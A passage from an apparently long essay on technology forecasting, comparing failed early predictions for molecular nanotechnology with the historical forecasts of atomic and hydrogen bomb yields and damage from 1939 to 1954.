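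Errors are a further problem because they build up over many steps. If each step has probability *e* of going wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per million steps, a part that takes a thousand steps comes out perfect 99.9 per cent of the time, while a machine that takes a billion steps essentially never does. At the error rate of the best DNA copying, the billion-step machine would be flawless 99 per cent of the time. Based on calculations, Drexler expected mechanosynthesis to be as reliable as switching in a computer, with spare parts to cover the failures.

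In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, reviewing the federal nanotechnology programme at Congress's request, considered such calculations and concluded that nobody yet knew whether assemblers could work. The committee found it difficult to predict the error rates, speed, efficiency or range of reactions of such systems. It knew of no experiments that would support a reliable prediction, and recommended doing some. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page about Freitas and Merkle's project, quotes the committee at length.

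### The dates people gave

Drexler disliked predicting how long people would take to do things, but people often asked him to. When Al Gore asked at a Senate hearing in June 1992, Drexler replied, according to Reason, that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major applications, which pointed to 2007. By 1999 Yudkowsky believed that Drexler was saying 2013, still about fifteen years away. A profile in MIT Technology Review gives his expectation less precisely, as a few decades.

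Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes the essay in which he gave that date, and summarises his view there as being that the technology would cause human extinction by default. He considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain.

He was well informed, but his forecast was still far off. He had seen a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, which reached the scale of atoms around 2035, but he dismissed it because researchers at IBM had already spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. According to *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*, placing those 35 atoms took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero. At that rate, a machine of a billion atoms would take about 70,000 years. Xenon also hardly bonds to anything, so the researchers could slide its atoms across a metal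 surface without doing the chemistry that an assembler needs.

Yudkowsky's "surest sign" that nanotechnology was near was the artificial atom, which a physicist had said could come in any shape. The same remark appears in Reason's article, where it refers to an empty space in a crystal that traps electrons, so nobody could pick one up and build with it.

He also argued that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would deliver nanotechnology overnight, since laboratories could already make any protein from its DNA. He may have been right, if a suitable protein exists. But there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 100-kilobyte files, and being able to make any protein does little to help find the right one.

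Other forecasters expected longer timelines. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected molecular assembly to be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Mihail Roco, an architect of the US government's nanotechnology programme, said in 2006 that artificial organs or nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. Freitas and Merkle drew up a plan for commercial nanofactories to be working by 2030.

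| Forecaster | Made | What would happen | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, in Reason | 1992 | Major applications | About 2007 "would not be surprising" | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky | By 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives | No later than 2010 | Did not happen |
| Drexler, according to Yudkowsky | By 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives | About 2013 | Did not happen |
| Smalley | 2001 | Self-copying mechanical assemblers | Never | Not refuted |
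| Kurzweil | 2003 | Molecular assembly in wide use | By the 2020s | Not so far |
| Jones | 2004 | Synthetic life that outdoes natural life | Not within 20 years | Correct |
| Roco | 2006 | Artificial organs or nanorobots | 2016 to 2036 | Still open |
| Freitas and Merkle | By about 2010 | Commercial nanofactories | 2030, with ideal funding | Still open |

The forecasts whose dates have passed were all too early, except for Jones's, which he made in answer to fears of grey goo. Smalley's "never" cannot be confirmed by any date. Drexler's "would not be surprising" is too vague to score as a probability, but he cannot claim that he got the date right.

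### The attempt to place two carbon atoms

Freitas and Merkle began their project informally in 2000, and by 2010 it involved 25 people at 13 institutions. They chose diamond and similar stiff materials, and started with the smallest useful job, depositing two bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

The tool was a small cage of carbon atoms with two germanium or silicon atoms at its tip, holding the carbon pair. A tool this small cannot grip, so it has to form a chemical bond with its load. In the group's computer simulations, lowering the tool was easy because the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts when the pair bonded to the diamond. Pulling the tool off while leaving the pair behind took about 5 electronvolts. The machine could supply that energy by pulling, but taking the pair back up took less, which was a specific case of Smalley's sticky-finger problem.

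When the researchers simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four runs out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, since a tool that worked half the time would fail at least four times in five runs about 19 per cent of the time. But even such a tool would place ten pairs in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. In a later paper, the group reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. This was surprising because success requires the state with the higher energy, and an experiment was needed to resolve the disagreement.

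The simulations also showed that two loaded tools could fuse if they met, or one could pull hydrogen off the other and become useless. A factory would have to keep millions of them apart. In September 2007 the group finished extending its calculations to 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, which it described as a complete set for building diamond and the tools themselves.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas in detail, agreed to try the experiments. The work began in October 2008 with about $3 million in funding for five years. He gave up on diamond after ten months. An experimenter has to see the individual atoms on the surface to know whether a tool has left two atoms there, and apparently only one group had ever managed that on this kind of diamond. The calculations about tools were of no use until someone could check the result in this way.

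Moriarty's team moved to silicon, which is much easier to image, and used a microscope tip to operate a mechanical switch on the surface, moving atoms already in place. Another team had moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003. So force could control chemical bonds on at least one material, but neither team had built a machine part.

Drexler had compared his theoretical studies to the chain-reaction calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project, but the experiments in the two fields were very different. Szilard and Zinn needed one afternoon and borrowed money to learn that fission releases neutrons, and a chain reaction sustains itself once each fission causes, on average, at least one more. A nanofactory has no single threshold like this. Each kind of bond needs its own tool and its own test, and success on silicon does not carry over to diamond.

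### Late, unfunded or impossible

Protein design arrived later than hoped, but it works. Calling mechanical assemblers late as well is generous, because it assumes that they are on their way, and until recently they had not passed the first experimental test.

Supporters can reasonably answer that hardly anyone paid for the work. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment that went into it at $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or $3.8 million in all. By the highest estimate, the federal nanotechnology programme has spent $45 billion since 2001. Freitas and Merkle's forecast was also conditional on ideal funding, so missing its early milestones does not refute it.

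Still, the ideal funding was only $1 million to $5 million a year, and by 2008 the project was close to the bottom of that range. Moriarty stopped working on diamond with more than four years left on his grant. The diamond surface, rather than a lack of money, stopped this experiment, although more money might have paid for better microscopes or for trying several materials at once.

Lack of money is an even weaker excuse for Drexler, because he had argued that the money would come. He held that many routes led to assemblers and that each would cover its costs by yielding useful products, until the assembler itself became too tempting to refuse. Useful products did come. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* lists quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, which improve television screens, and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells.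 In 2004, Jones had pointed to similar fatty containers for drugs. Companies could sell these products without getting any closer to an assembler, and they had little reason to go further.

The people who gave early dates badly underestimated the chemistry and the experimental work, but the evidence does not settle whether assemblers are possible. Smalley's argument about fingers did not rule them out, Jones found no physical law against them, and Moriarty's difficulty was with seeing the surface. Ten months of failure on one material is weak evidence about all materials. Drexler's supporters have not shown that assemblers are possible either, because their example, the ribosome, shows only that soft machines can build soft products.

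Machines modelled on biology have advanced further. Chemists in Britain have built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, swings it to a new position and releases it in response to changes in the surrounding solution. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. These devices move and carry molecules, but they do not build copies of themselves.

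Work on the mechanical route has also revived. In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published what the Nanofactory Collaboration calls the first comprehensive experimental path to a working nanofactory. More recently, *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, a post to an online discussion group, quoted a paper claiming "simultaneous spatial and chemical control over the mechanosynthetic fabrication of carbon structures". If other laboratories confirm the result, it will count against Smalley's claim that sticky fingers are unavoidable and show that carbon, like silicon, responds to mechanical control. Freitas and Merkle's plan would still require designing the machines, assembling them from finished parts, and running millions of production lines at once.

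## How strong would a uranium bomb be? From the 1939 claim to the hydrogen bomb tests

Between 1939 and 1954, physicists and politicians forecast how strong uranium explosions, and later hydrogen explosions, would be. Most of these forecasts turned out to be too low when compared with real explosions. No such comparison is possible for forecasts of what a molecular assembler could do, because no assembler exists.

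### Churchill's letter and Lindemann's briefing

Churchill (1948), in *The Gathering Storm*, explains why he wrote to Kingsley Wood, the air minister, on 5 August 1939. Britain had promised to defend Poland, and Churchill feared that the government would back out if Germany attacked. He thought Hitler might encourage this by bluffing about a secret weapon, since an overworked Cabinet would have trouble judging the claim. A Sunday newspaper had recently given prominent coverage to the energy in uranium, so Churchill warned Wood that German sympathisers would spread tales of an explosive "capable of wiping out London" to bring about "another surrender". He regarded the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, as the previous surrender.

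Churchill got his physics from Frederick Lindemann, who had occasionally talked to him about atomic energy and now briefed him again. Graham Farmelo's *Churchill, his nuclear scientists and the Bomb*, the prologue to his book on the subject, describes Lindemann as good at summarising science but not an expert in nuclear physics. Lindemann seems to have passed on the views of leading physicists, above all Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, including the mistake that appears in Churchill's letter.

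Churchill also had a motive for playing the danger down, because exaggerating it would have helped Hitler. Three days earlier Einstein had signed his letter to Roosevelt, which drew on much the same physics but warned that a large mass of uranium might explode with enormous force. Einstein expected such a bomb to be so massive that it would have to travel by ship, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. Churchill was also picturing a large mass of uranium but thought it would not explode with such force, and neither man gave a calculation.

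### The letter's other claims

Churchill was right that nobody would put the discovery to use on a large scale for several years. The first bomb exploded almost six years after he wrote. In the statement that Attlee and Churchill issued after Hiroshima, Churchill recalled that few scientists in 1939 would have ventured to predict a bomb by 1945. The date also depended on how much effort governments made. The United States began in earnest in 1942 and took three years, so a government that had started in August 1939 and worked at the same pace would have had a bomb in 1942, after what most people would still call several years.

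He was also right that only "a minor constituent of uranium", the isotope uranium-235, took part in the process that physicists were studying, and that extracting it would be slow. But he was wrong that nothing could happen on a large scale without extracting it. The Chicago reactor of 1942 ran on natural uranium. Reactors also turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which sustains a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does, and the bombs tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium. Lindemann could not have mentioned plutonium in August 1939 because nobody had discovered it yet.

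Churchill argued that experiments on the necessary scale would be impossible to keep secret, but as prime minister he did much to disprove this. Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* records that he told neither the War Cabinet nor the ministers for the armed services about the British project. The American project employed more than a hundred thousand people, yet the public learned what they had been making only when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. But Stalin knew a great deal from spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and he showed no surprise when Truman told him in July 1945 about a weapon of unusual force.

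Finally, Churchill pointed out that Germany controlled only a comparatively small amount of uranium, in the former Czechoslovakia. This was true when he wrote it in August 1939, but he treated it as if it would hold for the whole period he was forecasting. Within a year Germany had overrun Belgium, where a mining company kept large stocks of uranium from the Congo.

His general conclusion, that the Nazis had no uranium explosive, was correct and remained so until the end of the war. He was badly wrong only about the strength of the explosion. He wrote that as soon as the energy developed, the uranium would "explode with a mild detonation before any really violent effects can be produced". The Hiroshima bomb was more than 3,000 times as powerful as TNT of the same total weight, including the bomb's casing.

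### Why slow neutrons make a weak explosion

The physicist Otto Frisch, a refugee from Vienna and the nephew of Lise Meitner, made the same mistake a few months later, though he knew the subject as well as anyone. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), he and Meitner were the first to interpret Hahn's results as fission, and he then set up the first experiment designed to demonstrate it.

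Physicists knew how much energy a single fission released, but not how many nuclei would split before the uranium blew itself apart. Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, put the energy of one fission at about 200 million electronvolts. He gave two ways to calculate it, either by comparing the mass of the nucleus with the mass of its fragments or by working out how strongly the fragments repel each other. For example, uranium, with 92 protons, can split into barium, with 56, and krypton, with 36. If the centres of the two fragments start 15 millionths of a nanometre apart, their electrical repulsion gives them about 190 million electronvolts as they separate.

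Bohr argued in 1939 that a chain reaction in natural uranium would have to rely on slow neutrons splitting uranium-235, because uranium-238 slows down so many neutrons. In the first winter of the war, Frisch explained in a review of nuclear physics for the Chemical Society's annual report why slow neutrons could give only a modest explosion.

Slow neutrons take too long to produce a powerful explosion. Each one needs a good part of a millisecond to slow down and hit a nucleus, so the whole chain takes several milliseconds. In a kilogram of uranium-235 where each round of fission causes twice as many fissions in the next, about 55 doublings release some 2.3 million joules, roughly half the energy of a kilogram of TNT and enough to boil the uranium. The atoms of the vapour move at about 700 metres a second. If the next round takes a tenth of a millisecond, they travel seven centimetres in that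 time, so the uranium disperses and the neutrons escape.

One or two more doublings might occur first, which would make the uranium about as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Churchill had told Wood much the same thing, and Frisch later compared the result to a pile of gunpowder. Continuing to eighty doublings would have multiplied the energy by another 33 million.

Churchill's sentence was therefore correct for slow neutrons. But it did not mention slow neutrons or any other condition, so Wood could only have read it as a statement about uranium bombs in general. Frisch found the conclusion reassuring. Bohr supported it, and Frisch published it.

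### Fast neutrons in separated uranium

In February 1940 Frisch began to doubt what he had written. There are two isotopes to consider and two kinds of neutron, which makes four possible chain reactions:

| | Slow neutrons | Fast neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | Do not split it | Split it, but too many slow down and are lost |
| Uranium-235 | Split it readily, but take too long for a large explosion | Apparently not worked out before 1940 |

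Physicists had neglected fast neutrons in uranium-235 because nobody had more than a trace of the pure isotope, and few expected to get more. Frisch had been studying how to separate it and thought it could be done. He asked Rudolf Peierls, a theorist from Berlin who was also at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. According to Reed, Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass for fast neutrons in the autumn of 1939, but had put no numbers into it because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly.

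With fast neutrons, the chain reaction is faster than the expansion. A neutron released by fission travels at around 20,000 kilometres a second, and in solid uranium-235 it takes about a hundredth of a millionth of a second to split another nucleus. Eighty rounds of fission therefore take less than a millionth of a second. During the last 25 rounds, atoms moving at 700 metres a second would cover less than a fifth of a millimetre. The atoms speed up as the uranium becomes extremely hot, and it eventually flies apart here too, but Frisch and Peierls estimated that about eighty rounds would happen first.

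The eightieth round of doubling consists of 2⁸⁰ fissions, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Each fission releases 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the round releases about 3.9 × 10¹³ joules. A thousand tons of TNT release about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so this is equivalent to about 9,000 tons of TNT. All the earlier rounds together release almost as much energy. The calculation is idealised, since in a real lump many neutrons escape and the number of fissions less than doubles each round, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

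In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that such a "super-bomb" would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. In the technical part, they estimated several thousand tons for a bomb containing five kilograms of uranium. A typical bomb of the period weighed 500 pounds, as Reed notes, so even the lower figure equalled at least 4,000 of them exploding at once. Frisch and Peierls thought the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city, as the blasts at Hiroshima and Nagasaki later did.

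Frisch's review compared the explosion to that of a pile of gunpowder. Within a few months, or perhaps weeks, his estimate in the memorandum was thousands of tons of dynamite. No new experiment prompted the change. He used the same facts about fission but considered a case that he and everyone else had left out, a bomb made of separated uranium-235. Churchill had come close to considering it. He told Wood that large-scale results would require separated uranium-235, but then described the explosion as if separation made no difference to its size.

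### A critical mass 77 times too small

Frisch and Peierls said the critical size was "about one pound". Their working figure was about 600 grams, a ball no bigger than a golf ball. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, 77 times their working figure. Built as described, their five-kilogram bomb would have held only about a ninth of a critical mass and would not have exploded.

Frisch and Peierls's main error was to assume that uranium-235 had a cross section of 10 barns for fission by fast neutrons. The modern figure is about 1.2. The cross section is the target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron, and a barn is a trillionth of a trillionth of a square centimetre. The larger the cross section, the shorter the distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, and the smaller the ball of uranium can be. In their formula, the radius is inversely proportional to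 the cross section and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a cross section eight times too large gives a critical mass about 500 times too small.

On that reckoning the critical mass should be about 300 kilograms, but it is actually 46. The difference comes from a second error in the opposite direction. Neutrons often bounce off nuclei without splitting them, which keeps them inside the ball longer, so a smaller ball is enough. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) criticises the memorandum for ignoring this scattering, which physicists already knew to be large. It adds that the assumed fission cross section was twenty times the value known in 1940, and calls both assumptions physically wrong.

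Other historians are more forgiving of the calculation. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) calls the result a gross underestimate based on conjecture, but defends the 10-barn figure as reasonable at the time. Reed's longer study, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), finds the analysis fundamentally sound, although its critical mass was far too low. Nobody then had enough separated uranium-235 to measure its response to fast neutrons, so any figure for it was partly a guess.

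The guess was also lucky for anyone who wanted the bomb project to start. If Frisch and Peierls had put the cross section known in 1940 into the same formula, still leaving out scattering, the radius would have been twenty times larger and the mass 8,000 times larger, or nearly five tons of uranium-235. They might then have told the government that a bomb was not feasible, or written nothing.

They did warn readers that the critical size was "the only uncertainty", because it depended on unconfirmed theoretical ideas, and that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build. They proposed separating a small amount of uranium to settle the point. Most forecasters are less careful than this. But they were still "fairly confident" of a pound or so, which was far too confident for a quantity that depends on the cube of a guessed value.

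The low critical mass made the bomb look easier to build than it was. Frisch and Peierls thought that separating enough uranium might take only several months in the best case, that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive", and that a German plant might be too small to attract attention. The American separation plants needed a new town in Tennessee, which had about 75,000 inhabitants by 1945, and took more than two years from the start of construction to supply the uranium for one bomb. Churchill had thought that work on such a scale could not stay secret, but the enemy never found out about it.

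### Taylor's blast and the MAUD report

Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson set up a committee, code-named MAUD, on the uranium bomb. Its members included James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson made them consultants.

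The committee began with "more skepticism than belief", in the words of its final report, which Ptak (2008) reprints. By the spring of 1941 Chadwick had come to think a nuclear bomb was inevitable, and he wanted to know what it would do to a city. He asked G. I. Taylor, the leading British authority on explosions, who answered in a handwritten letter on 10 May.

Taylor estimated a blast equal to 300 to 500 tons of TNT by assuming that a uranium bomb would be 50 to 75 per cent less efficient at producing a blast than ordinary explosive of the same energy. The 50 per cent figure was about right, since a nuclear explosion in the air puts roughly half of its energy into the blast.

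The energy estimate, equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT on Chadwick's data, was too low. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 would release that much if half of one per cent of it split. The Hiroshima bomb carried about six times as much uranium and split somewhat more than one per cent of it. Together, these differences made the real explosion about fifteen times as large as the one Taylor worked from.

Treating the rest of the energy as hot air was reasonable for calculating blast, but it left out a good deal of the damage, because much of the heat leaves the fireball at once as a flash of light and infrared radiation. At Hiroshima the flash burned people well over a mile away and started fires across the city. The MAUD committee made Taylor's note an appendix to its report and based its damage estimate on it.

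In that report, finished in the summer of 1941, the committee concluded that a bomb with 25 pounds of active material would equal 1,800 tons of TNT in destructive effect. If that figure refers to blast, as Taylor's part in it suggests, it should be compared with about half of Hiroshima's 15,000 tons, which makes it too low by a factor of about four. The committee also overestimated how soon a bomb could be built. It expected the material for the first one to be ready by the end of 1943, about eighteen months before the Americans had enough.

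By then Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, had changed his mind. In August 1941 he told Churchill that it would be unforgivable to let Germany develop the process first. According to the Churchill Archive, Churchill told his military chiefs that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but that Britain must not stand in the way of improvement. He authorised a full-scale effort at once. The remark shows how little the new estimates had changed his picture of the weapon, but he no longer needed an accurate one to make the decision, because once a German bomb was a serious possibility, it hardly mattered whether the yield would be 1,000 tons or 15,000.

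### The Trinity betting pool

On 16 July 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, under the code name Trinity. Frisch and Peierls both watched. The scientists had run a betting pool on the yield beforehand. According to the usual account, Norman Ramsey bet on zero, the laboratory's director Robert Oppenheimer on 300 tons of TNT, the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky on 1,400, the head of the theoretical division Hans Bethe on 8,000, and Edward Teller on 45,000.

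Isidor Rabi won the betting pool with 18,000 tons. The first measurements gave slightly more than that, the official figure later became 21,000, and a reanalysis at Los Alamos in 2021 raised it to about 24,800. Rabi's win is weak evidence of good judgement, because he arrived late and took a number that nobody else wanted. Players in a pool also have a reason to choose figures away from everyone else's, so their bets are not quite forecasts.

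Teller's bet was 150 times Oppenheimer's, even though both were among the best-informed people in the world and the test was imminent. The bets differed partly because the device was new and might have partially failed, which would have favoured the low bets. The other reason is that a chain reaction grows by doubling. A factor of 150 is only about seven doublings, which fast neutrons complete in less than a tenth of a millionth of a second. To predict the yield within a factor of two, the theorists had to know when the chain reaction would stop to within roughly a hundredth of a millionth of a second.

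The Churchill Archive reports that the Americans told Churchill of a yield "exceeding all expectations". The official figure was more than twice as high as four of the six bets above, but less than half of Teller's.

These forecasts can be scored only as precisely as the explosions were measured. Nobody measured the Hiroshima explosion as closely as the one in New Mexico, and published figures differ. The Churchill Archive gives 12,500 tons of TNT, but 15,000 is now the more usual figure.

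### Castle Bravo

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which supplies much of its energy. The first full-scale American test, in November 1952, released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, nearly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Churchill was prime minister again by then, but according to the Institute for Advanced Study, he did not grasp how destructive the new weapon was until February 1954, when he read a report of a speech by the American congressman Sterling Cole.

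On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was about 15 million tons, still the largest of any American explosion.

The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it breaks up into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had counted on this reaction and treated the other isotope, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. The explosion supplied plenty of fast neutrons, so there was far more tritium to fuse than the designers had calculated.

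The yield was 9 million tons of TNT higher than forecast, a difference equal to about 600 Hiroshima bombs. A factor of two and a half was a small error compared with those in the earlier forecasts, but for people nearby the difference in tons matters more than the ratio.

Frisch and Peierls also predicted in their 1940 memorandum that anyone who entered the bombed area, even days after the explosion, would die, and that the radioactivity might kill people several miles downwind. For Hiroshima this was too pessimistic. The bomb exploded about 600 metres up and drew little soil into its cloud, and most of the people who went into the city in the following days survived. Several miles was far too short a distance for Bravo, a much larger bomb that exploded close to the ground and threw up a great mass of pulverised coral. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands about a hundred miles away,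 where people developed radiation sickness, and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September.

However, another device in the same test series, fired in April, yielded little more than a tenth of the million tons its designers expected.

On 1 March 1955, exactly a year after the Bravo test, Churchill gave his last great speech in the House of Commons, on the hydrogen bomb. He said he was no expert, but that during his long friendship with Lindemann he had tried "to follow and even predict the evolution of events". He quoted his prediction from "Fifty Years Hence", published in 1931.

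### Wrong numbers and missing processes

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Result | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill, 1939 | Power for its weight | About that of ordinary explosives | More than 3,000 times TNT | Understated |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Critical mass | About 0.6 kg | About 46 kg | Overstated |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Yield | 1,000 to several thousand tons | About 15,000 tons at Hiroshima | Understated |
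| Taylor, 1941 | Blast | 300 to 500 tons | Roughly 7,500 tons at Hiroshima | Understated |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Destructive effect | 1,800 tons | Roughly 7,500 tons at Hiroshima, counting blast only | Understated |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 | Overstated |
| Trinity pool, 1945 | Yield | 0 to 45,000 tons | About 21,000 tons | Some too low, some too high |
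| Bravo's designers, 1954 | Yield | About 6 million tons | About 15 million tons | Understated |

After 1939 the British forecasters underestimated both the bomb's power, which understated the danger, and the difficulty of building it, which overstated the danger. A minister who believed the MAUD report would have prepared for a bomb that was weaker than the real one and arrived earlier.

Some of the large errors came from putting a wrong number into a sound formula, and none is known to have come from a slip in arithmetic. Frisch and Peierls used a wrong fission cross section, and Taylor used a wrong energy figure that Chadwick gave him. Errors like these shrink as people measure the quantities involved. Between the memorandum and the MAUD report, the estimate of the uranium needed rose from about a pound to 25 pounds, and the Americans later raised it again.

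Other errors came from leaving out a process. Frisch's review and Churchill's letter left out fast neutrons in separated uranium-235, the memorandum left out scattering, Taylor's estimate left out the heat flash, and the Bravo calculation left out the break-up of lithium-7. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed these omissions, because it was correct for the processes included.

A margin of error helps more when a forecast uses a wrong number than when it leaves out a process. Frisch and Peierls knew which number they were guessing, so they could have given a range for the critical mass, from a pound to several tons. The designers of Bravo could have varied every quantity in their calculation to get a range around the predicted yield of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield of 15 million tons might still have fallen outside that range, because the calculation left out the reaction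 that caused the difference.

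## Comparing new weapons with existing ones: atomic bombs after Hiroshima, and nanotechnology

In August 1939, Churchill doubted that a uranium bomb would be much more dangerous than an ordinary one, and nobody could yet check. After the bombings of August 1945, some experienced people visited the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and reached much the same opinion. They were making an equivalence claim, which holds that a new weapon only matches existing ones and is therefore no more dangerous. They had good evidence that the atomic bomb only matched existing weapons, but it does not follow that the bomb was no more dangerous.

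### The bombers it would have taken

The best evidence came from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry into the effects of Allied bombing. In July 1946 it estimated that 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary weapons could have done what one aircraft did at Hiroshima. They would have carried 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which scatter metal to kill people. The Survey assumed the average accuracy of B-29 crews in the last three months of the war and the same conditions as on 6 August, when the attack was a surprise and few people had taken shelter.

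The estimate fits what those crews had already done. In ten days in March 1945 they flew 1,595 sorties against four Japanese cities, dropped 9,373 tons of bombs and burned 31 square miles, or about 300 tons and 51 sorties per square mile. The atomic bomb flattened a little over four square miles of Hiroshima. At the March rate, burning the same area would have taken about 1,200 tons and 210 sorties. But the results of raids varied widely: the first burned 15 square miles of Tokyo, while a raid of similar size on Nagoya two days later burned two square miles.

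Attacks that destroyed the same area could kill very different numbers of people. A single raid on Yokohama, a city of 900,000, destroyed 47 per cent of it in under an hour but killed fewer than 5,000 people. Hiroshima had about 245,000 people left after evacuations, and the Bombing Survey estimated that the atomic bomb killed 60,000 to 70,000. Later estimates were higher. The Survey's imaginary air fleet presumably carried 500 tons of fragmentation bombs to match this higher death toll.

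The same summary gives 125 bombers for Nagasaki, but an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute says the Survey estimated 270. The Survey's figure of 220 for Hiroshima is therefore little more precise than "a few hundred".

### De Seversky's ten-ton bomb

Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer and the author of *Victory Through Air Power*, toured Hiroshima and Nagasaki on his way to report to the US secretary of war. He told an army newspaper that people had "greatly overemphasized" the bomb's power (Graham 1945, *De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized*). He said that Hiroshima had collapsed because its houses were rotten wood holding up heavy tile roofs, and that concrete buildings were still standing in the ruins. According to *Time*, he told reporters in Tokyo that the bomb would have done no more damage to an American city of steel and concrete than ten tons of TNT.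 In February 1946 he made his case to a much larger public in a *Reader's Digest* article titled "Atomic Bomb Hysteria".

De Seversky also said that two hundred B-29s could have done the same job, which is close to the official figure. But two hundred B-29s carry about 2,000 tons, so the quality of the buildings would have to explain the other factor of two hundred, and it cannot. At Hiroshima the blast flattened both brick buildings and wooden houses as far away as 7,300 feet. Reinforced concrete buildings did much better, and most suffered structural damage only within 700 feet at Hiroshima and 2,000 feet at Nagasaki.

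American cities had many brick and wooden buildings. Reader Supported News' *That Day at Hiroshima*, a reprint of an early visitor's account, quotes the Survey's engineers, who thought that "the overwhelming bulk of buildings in American cities" would not withstand an atomic bomb a mile away. People were not necessarily safe inside buildings that stayed standing. About fifty concrete buildings survived in the centre of Hiroshima, but fire gutted most of them.

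### Why 15,000 tons did the work of 600

De Seversky was right that the bomb's yield gave an exaggerated idea of the damage. A city is nearly flat, but an explosion spreads in every direction, through a volume of air that grows as the cube of the distance. The distance at which the blast still has a given pressure therefore grows only as the cube root of the yield, and the area within that distance grows as the yield to the power two-thirds.

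A 15,000-ton explosion therefore reaches about 25 times as far as a one-ton explosion and wrecks about 600 times the area. If their effects did not overlap, 15,000 one-ton bombs would wreck about 25 times as much area as the single large bomb.

The rule works only for large explosions. The British mathematician William Penney knew this before the atomic bomb existed. The pressure from a small bomb lasts only a few thousandths of a second, which is too short to push a heavy wall far, so the damage depends on impulse, the pressure multiplied by the time it lasts. Damage per ton then rises in proportion to the cube root of the bomb's weight. The pressure from a large bomb lasts so long that a wall falls if the peak pressure exceeds its strength, and damage per ton then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the weight.

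Penney (1944), in *Height of Burst of the Gadget*, placed the change between the two at charges of one to four tons, where damage per ton was about constant in tests on a model town. If damage per ton starts to fall only at four tons, the Hiroshima bomb did as much damage as nearly 1,000 one-ton charges instead of 600, but both figures are far below 15,000.

Truman had announced a yield of 20,000 tons of TNT. The British Mission to Japan, which studied both cities, found somewhat less blast damage than it would have expected from that yield, particularly at Hiroshima. It suspected that nobody knew accurately how fast damage per ton falls as bombs get larger. The announced yield was also too high for the Hiroshima bomb, which yielded about 15,000 tons. By the two-thirds rule, 15,000 tons wreck 17 per cent less area than 20,000.

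Before Hiroshima, a British committee under Henry Tizard had overestimated the bomb's power. In June 1945 it told ministers that one bomber with an atomic bomb could do as much damage as 1,000 with ordinary bombs, according to The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'*. That is between four and five times the American figure for Hiroshima.

### Blackett's thousands of bombs

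Patrick Blackett, a physicist who spent much of the Second World War applying scientific methods to military operations, published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He was interested in how many atomic bombs it would take to win a war. According to Fowler's *P.M.S. Blackett* (1949), he counted one atomic bomb as equal to 2,000 tons of ordinary explosive, which agrees with the Survey's figure.

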